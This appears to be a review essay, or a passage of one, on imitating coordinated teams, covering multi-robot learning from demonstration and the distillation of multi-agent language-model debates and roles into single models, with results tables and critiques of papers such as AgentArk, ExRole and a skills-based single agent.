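Solo demonstrations are efficient because each policy has fewer situations to cover. However, when Peters and colleagues kept only the term for the cube's distance from the goal, the solo policies did much worse, while a policy trained on joint demonstrations did about as well as before. The joint demonstrations already showed one arm handling the cube while the other kept clear.

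The drawback is centralised execution. One controller must receive the state of both arms, choose both sets of actions and, in this task, simulate where each candidate plan would move the cube. Peters and colleagues argue that connecting robots is often easier than collecting joint demonstrations. That is plausible for two arms at the same table, but less so for drones that may lose radio contact. If one partner is a person, the controller cannot choose that partner's actions.

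### Learned messages and taught coordinators

*Mixed-Initiative Multiagent Apprenticeship Learning for Human Training of Robot Teams* (Seraj, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) presents MixTURE, a method for training robots that can also send one another messages while they work. In one task, some robots can find fires but not put them out, while others can put them out but not see them. One expert gives the actions for the robots one at a time, and the robots learn their own messages. Training adjusts the messages so that each robot acts more like the expert. An extra network is trained to reconstruct each message from the team's actions and the messages the sender received, which encourages the robots to use messages consistently.

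On the hardest version, with ten robots and synthetic demonstrations, the team needed 56 steps on average. Song and colleagues' method, which copied demonstrated messages as well as actions, averaged 80 steps, apparently the maximum allowed. On the easiest search task, the two were almost equal, at 11.2 and 11.7 steps. In a study, 55 people reported 44% less workload and rated the system 46% more usable when they did not have to demonstrate messages.

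The learned messages compensate for each robot seeing less than the expert did. They were not copied from the demonstrations, which contained no communication between demonstrators because one expert made every decision. The messages work between the robots that trained together, but a person joining the team would not know what they meant.

In earlier work, the trainer taught the coordination explicitly. In *Hierarchical Multi-Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sullivan and Luke (2011) taught four robots to patrol an area, chase an intruder and return to base. When the robots ran identical behaviours without a coordinator, those that hadn't seen the intruder did not join the chase, and others kept searching after a teammate had caught it. The trainer then taught a software coordinator when to switch the whole group between behaviours. Its only inputs were whether any robot saw the intruder,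 whether any had finished, and whether all had.

In *Learning from Demonstration with Swarm Hierarchies*, Sullivan and Luke (2012) added coordinators of coordinators. In simulation, 625 agents under 156 controllers collected far more boxes than 625 independent agents, although the larger boxes were chosen to require coordination. Teaching the basic skills took 30 to 40 minutes, and each level of controllers took a few minutes more. Training was quick partly because the trainer broke the task into simple parts and fixed the hierarchy by hand.

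### Which of the workable conventions?

All these methods replace the missing team recording with another source of coordination.

| Method | Source of the coordination | What the robots share while acting |
|---|---|---|
| R2BC | A person responding to the other robots | Nothing |
| IBMARL | The same person, then a task reward | Nothing |
| Solo demonstrations with team training | A task reward | Nothing |
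| Coordinated Diffusion | A cost function | One controller for all |
| MixTURE | An expert who directs every robot, and learned messages | Messages |
| Hierarchical training | Coordinators taught by the trainer | Reports and orders |

These sources can make a team effective without making it behave like any particular existing team. Three agents can divide three landmarks in six ways, and the reward for covering all three is the same in each case. A real team may always send Alice to the left landmark because she went there on the first day. Training on the reward may produce any of the six divisions, whereas a recording of the real team would show which one it used.

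The same goes for which doorway the sofa movers choose, or for a private agreement that a raised hand means "swap jobs". A designer can write a known convention into a cost function, and a former team member can follow it while driving each robot in turn, but neither can include an agreement they never heard about. A recording might not reveal that agreement either, but it could show the swaps that followed.

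This is a problem when a robot joins an existing group, but not when robots work only with one another. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) studied the case of a learner joining a group. In self-play, copies of a learner practise together, and in the paper's games they could arrive at any of several incompatible conventions. Training at the same time on a small amount of the group's recorded behaviour led the learner to the group's convention. In a stag hunt, it learned conventions that self-play alone would have been very unlikely to find. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that the added data increase the range of starting points from which self-play reaches the group's convention. The recording can be short because self-play teaches the skills, and the data mainly have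 to show which convention the group uses.

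## What survives when a team of language models is copied?

The division of labour in a team of language models is usually written down, whereas people often follow unwritten conventions. Developers give each member a prompt, such as an instruction to verify the others' answers, and the members work by sending each other text. A log of a run can therefore contain the stated roles, every message and the order in which the members acted. The equivalent for Alice and Rob would be a recording of everything they said, along with their job titles.

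People who copy a team of language models often want a single model, because running several is slow and expensive, whereas imitators of football teams wanted a policy for every player. A single model also avoids the doorway problem. It writes one word at a time, and each word can depend on those before it, so Rob's choice can match the one the model has just written for Alice.

Even such a full log leaves some of the structure hidden. A member called the "verifier" that approves every answer may be checking carefully and finding no faults, or it may approve anything. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, point out that a verifier that always runs and one that runs only after a disagreement may give the same results in routine cases. An observer who sees only the results needs cases in which the members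 disagree to tell the two apart. It can also be unclear whether a member chose an action or the surrounding software, called the harness, forced it. Someone copying the team can pass on a model's habit through training, but may have to rebuild a rule that the harness enforces.

### Training one model on a team's debates

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, tried to put the benefits of a debate into a single model. Five copies of a teacher model worked on each problem for up to three rounds. Each first wrote its own solution, then read the others' solutions and could revise its own. Another model checked the final answers against the correct ones. The researchers then trained smaller models, the students, in three ways:

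- Agreed answer with reasoning: the student learns to reproduce a successful solution, including the steps that lead to the answer. This is ordinary behaviour cloning.
- Varied paths: a judge model selects up to three correct solutions that take different approaches, and the student learns from all of them.
- Criticism and revision: a scoring model learns to prefer steps that agree with the debate's consensus over steps from other members' solutions. The student then writes several solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the average for the group.

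In the third method, the student learns from a score that summarises which steps held up in the debate, instead of copying the criticisms.

For a student with eight billion parameters, the first method took about six hours on one high-end graphics processor, and the second took about eight hours. The third took about 20 hours on eight processors, or 20 times as much computing as the second. These figures exclude the computing used for the debates, which all three methods share.

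The table shows the percentage of problems each student solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The students trained on GSM8K debates among copies of Qwen3-32B, except in the "answers only" column, where they trained on the correct answers with no reasoning and no team.

| Student | Before training | Answers only | Answer with reasoning | Varied paths | Criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
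| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |

Training on answers alone made four of the five students worse, so the written reasoning matters a great deal in mathematics. Varied paths gave the largest average gain, 5.0 points, compared with 3.3 for criticism and 1.8 for single solutions. Gemma-7B's gains account for much of each average, however. Criticism was the only method that improved every student.

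The pattern was different on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Among the three methods of training on debates, criticism was the best for all five students, with an average gain of 2.6 points. But training on the correct answers alone gained 5.7 points, so for questions that depend mainly on medical facts, the debates took more resources and helped less.

These comparisons don't separate the benefit of the team from the benefit of learning from a larger model. In a more informative test, Qwen3-8B learned from debates among copies of itself, so the team was the teacher's only advantage. Criticism raised its GSM8K score from 88.2% to 88.4%, or about three more of the 1,319 test problems, and the other two methods lowered it. A score of 88% left little room for improvement, so a harder test might show a larger effect. Still, the result gives little reason to credit the debate with most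 of the gains in the table.

Two other results support the same conclusion. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own solutions without a team, improved GSM8K performance by 0.99%, compared with 1.62% for criticism. Luo and colleagues also report that their methods work with data from self-consistency, in which a model answers several times independently, without any criticism, and the most common answer is chosen.

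They conclude that the size of the scoring model matters more than the size of the student, but their results barely support this. With a small student, average GSM8K accuracy was 42.63% whether the scoring model had 0.6 billion or 8 billion parameters. With a large student, the larger scoring model raised accuracy only from 88.52% to 88.59%. Increasing the number of debaters from five to 10 or 20 helped the largest Qwen student a little, but didn't help the smallest and sometimes made it worse.

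A habit of checking did seem to carry over. Another language model rated how well the smallest student checked its intermediate steps. The student scored 2.41 before training, 3.48 after training on single solutions, 4.04 after varied paths and 4.07 after criticism. Varied paths were thus almost as good at producing text that looks like self-checking as criticism, which takes far more resources.

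The first two methods also leave out some of the team's behavior, because the students never learn to imitate a solution that ends in the wrong answer. They don't learn, for example, from a debater who talks the others out of a correct answer. This omission makes sense for building a better problem-solver, but it would be a mistake for someone who wanted to predict when the real team would fail.

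### Recovering roles from the log

In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) kept the team and used its logs to give it new roles. Each team had three members, all running the same model. The members took turns to search documents, send messages or give a final answer. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and a team had at most six turns.

The method describes each turn with 30 numbers. They include how often the member has searched, answered and sent messages so far, how often its searches have found useful evidence, what the rest of the team has been doing and how many turns remain. They leave out the wording of the question and the documents. As in the football study by Silva and Chernova, roles come from summaries of behaviour, but here the summaries must also help predict what happens later.

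An encoder network compresses the 30 numbers into a short vector. It learns to use that vector to predict the same member's next action, whether that member will find useful evidence later, and the team's final reward. Future events serve only as training targets, not as encoder input. A clustering algorithm then groups the vectors. On MuSiQue, one of the question sets, the method found three clusters in 323 turns from 64 runs.

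A fixed scoring rule gives each cluster one of four names: Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier or Analyst. It first matches the cluster and name that fit each other best, then the best-fitting pair remaining. As with the two football players earlier, taking the best match first can force a poor match elsewhere. The clusters come from the data, but a person chose the possible names and the instructions that go with them.

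Each member then receives one role for the whole run, given as a readable instruction and a marker in its text. In one version of the method, the marker also changes which of the model's trainable parts are most active. That version did no better overall than the simpler version, so the results below are for the simpler version unless stated otherwise.

The last step trains the team by reinforcement learning. If every turn received the same credit for a correct answer, a useless search would earn as much as the search that found the evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore add credit for each turn, based on the rewards from that turn onwards:

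Uₜ = rₜ + 0.9rₜ₊₁ + 0.9²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose three turns receive rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1. Their totals are 0.99, 1.10 and 1.00, so the second turn gets the most credit because it received its own reward and led to the correct answer. The method normalises these totals within the run, multiplies them by 0.35 and adds them to the credit for the whole run.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on 200 questions from each of three sets. The team searched a limited collection of documents for the first two sets and all of Wikipedia for the third, HotpotQA.

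| | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
| Three agents, no roles | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Three agents, hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Three agents, random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| Three agents, induced roles shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| Three agents, induced roles | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |

Hand-written roles of planner, solver and verifier did worse than no roles on the first two sets. Induced roles did much better there, but on HotpotQA the team that used them did worse than every other three-agent team.

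The roles may also contribute less to the advantage on MuSiQue than the table suggests. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained four versions that differed only in whether they used induced roles and whether they assigned credit to each turn.

| | Credit for each turn | Credit for the whole run only |
|---|---|---|
| Induced roles | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| No induced roles | 26.5 | 29.0 |

Each question is worth half a percentage point. With neither component, the team answered only two fewer questions correctly than with both. But the team without roles in the main comparison scored 20.0%, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. The main comparison kept the model, the interface and the evaluation the same, but other differences in training may explain much of the 11.5-point gap. Roles added seven correct answers with credit for each turn and one without it. Each result comes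 from a single training run, so the gain of seven could partly be luck.

Another experiment, with 3,600 runs, moved roles between members and changed the speaking order to test whether a role was more than a name for a particular member or a place in that order. Adding the role improved predictions of a member's action even when the predictor already included the member's identity and the stage. Members searched on 96.6% of their turns as Researchers, 85.8% as Analysts and 61.3% as Verifiers. The distance between the action patterns of different roles was about 60 times the distance between those of different members in the same role.

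This shows convincingly that the trained model follows its role instructions, but not that the members of the original team had those roles, because the instructions themselves could create the differences. To test recovery, one could log a team with known roles, hide the labels and count how many turns the method assigned to the right role. The existing evidence for recovery is that three repetitions of the clustering agreed moderately well, with adjusted Rand indices from 0.61 to 0.85. Four or five roles formed slightly better clusters than three, so the analyst still partly chose the number of roles.

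### Replacing the team with one agent's skills

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) starts from the team's written instructions instead of its logs. Each member's job becomes a skill, with a description of when to use it and instructions for doing it. Handovers between members become rules about what each skill should produce for the next. One model can then do the team's work in a single call.

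| | Correct, team | Correct, one agent | Tokens, team and one agent | Seconds, team and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% | 92% | 1,407 and 616 | 10.6 and 7.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 100% | 100% | 1,400 and 749 | 7.2 and 3.0 |
| HotpotQA | 84% | 88% | 4,359 and 1,816 | 11.7 and 4.6 |

On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and took half the time. Most of the saving comes from not repeating the problem and earlier work to each member. The programming score measures only whether the code had valid syntax, so it can't show whether the reviewing skill found any bugs. Li also didn't test the same model without the skills. A plain request to solve the problem carefully might have worked as well, which would mean there was little teamwork to preserve.

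The agent in these tests had only three or four skills and used them in a set pattern. With a longer list, it has to choose the right one. Li tested this separately with artificial lists of five to 200 skills. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. The fitted curve has the form

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy for short lists, κ is the list length at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ controls how steep the fall is. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was 92 and γ was 1.72. With α at about 0.97, the formula gives 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200. Li calls this a phase transition, but those numbers describe a fairly steady decline. The other model was GPT-4o. Both date from 2024, so the thresholds probably don't apply to current models.

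Similarity between skills mattered more than their number. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When half the skills were lookalikes, such as "compute the average" beside "add the numbers", accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. Longer instructions made no clear difference. Even a small team may therefore be hard to compress into one agent if its members have overlapping jobs, unless someone rewrites the job descriptions to make the differences clear.

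### How much of the coordination should the copy keep?

A team does some things only because it has several members. For example, one member may summarise its findings for another, which is pointless when a single model does both jobs. The survey by Luo and colleagues describes AdaSkill, a method that keeps a team's tools and knowledge but drops much of its fixed procedure. That procedure can hurt a single agent when a task has many good solutions, because it forces the agent to solve the task the team's way.

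Other methods keep more of the team's structure. MAGDi, also in the survey, records a discussion as a graph of correct and incorrect steps, with links showing who replied to whom, and trains a smaller model on it. Agent Harness Distillation tries to reproduce the control rules by sending test cases to the original system and adjusting the copy until it reacts the same way. This is closer to querying the team than to observing it, and it can reveal rules that ordinary runs never trigger.

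The value of copying a team depends on what one model could do with the same resources. If a team uses 5,000 tokens on a problem and does better than a single model that uses 1,000, the extra computation may be the reason. One remedy is to let the single model try five times and take its most common answer. A model trained to copy the team should also be compared with a student trained on the same amount of reasoning from one teacher. The survey recommends matching both the amount of training and the budget for running the agents, but neither it nor the experiments on debates, induced roles and skills give results from such a comparison.

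### What one model cannot inherit

Li states three conditions for replacing a team exactly: the members' work can be put in sequence, they all see the whole history, and they use the same underlying model. On this account, private information, independent sampling and debate rule out an exact copy. This need not conflict with AgentArk's training on debates, which aims only for a better problem-solver, whereas Li requires the copy to give every possible output the same probability as the team does. The conditions are part of Li's theory, and the experiments cover only teams that meet them.

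The separation of private information is the clearest example of what is lost when a single model copies a team. Suppose one model reads patients' notes, another reads the staff rota, and together they schedule operations. A single model that receives both files can do the scheduling, perhaps better than the pair, but the part that handles the rota now has access to the notes. Training the model to imitate the pair more closely cannot restore the separation.

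A model that learns only from their messages may lack the information behind them. For example, when the first model writes that Tuesday is too soon for a patient, the reason is in notes that the copy cannot see. The copy may learn to object just as confidently without knowing anything about the patient. The experiments above did not test this, because all the debaters in AgentArk saw the same problem, and the members in ExRole shared a message board and the latest evidence.

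It is harder to judge whether a student keeps the benefit of the team's independent errors. If each of five members is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A student can learn the answers that won such votes and may do better on similar problems. On a new problem, however, it gives one answer, with no other votes to correct a mistake. Sampling it five times and taking a vote would restore some of the protection but would also require much of the team's computation.

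The original team may have had less of this protection than its size suggests. Suppose five copies of a model share a misconception that makes all of them wrong on 20% of problems. On the other problems, each copy is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each still averages 70% overall. The vote is now right only 79% of the time, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 80%.

Using different models should make shared misconceptions less common. Luo and colleagues tried this with debates among five models from different developers or families. Of the student models trained on these debates, Qwen3-1.7B gained about half a point and Gemma-7B gained between 1.9 and 2.7 points. Gemma-7B had gained about 12 to 15 points from GSM8K debates among copies of one model. The training data may have differed, so this doesn't show that diversity is harmful, but there is no sign that its benefits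 passed to the student.

An example in the same paper shows how a copy can appear to check its work without getting an independent opinion. The problem is to add up 5 green, 10 blue, 9 pink and 3 yellow eggs. All five debaters get 27, so the debate has no error to correct. The trained student also gets 27, then repeats the calculation and labels its reasoning correct. If it had misread the number of blue eggs, repeating the calculation would probably have repeated the mistake.

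Parallel work affects a team's speed more than its ability. If four members can each search a different archive in ten seconds, the team finishes in ten seconds, while a single agent that searches them in turn takes 40. Li's single agent was faster than the teams it replaced, but those teams worked mostly in sequence, so replacing them lost little parallel work. A copy that keeps the team's harness can still run independent jobs at the same time.

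Several copies of the trained model could also work side by side, but they would need a way to divide the job, as the copied predators without roles did. A different number in each copy's prompt would be enough to tell them apart.
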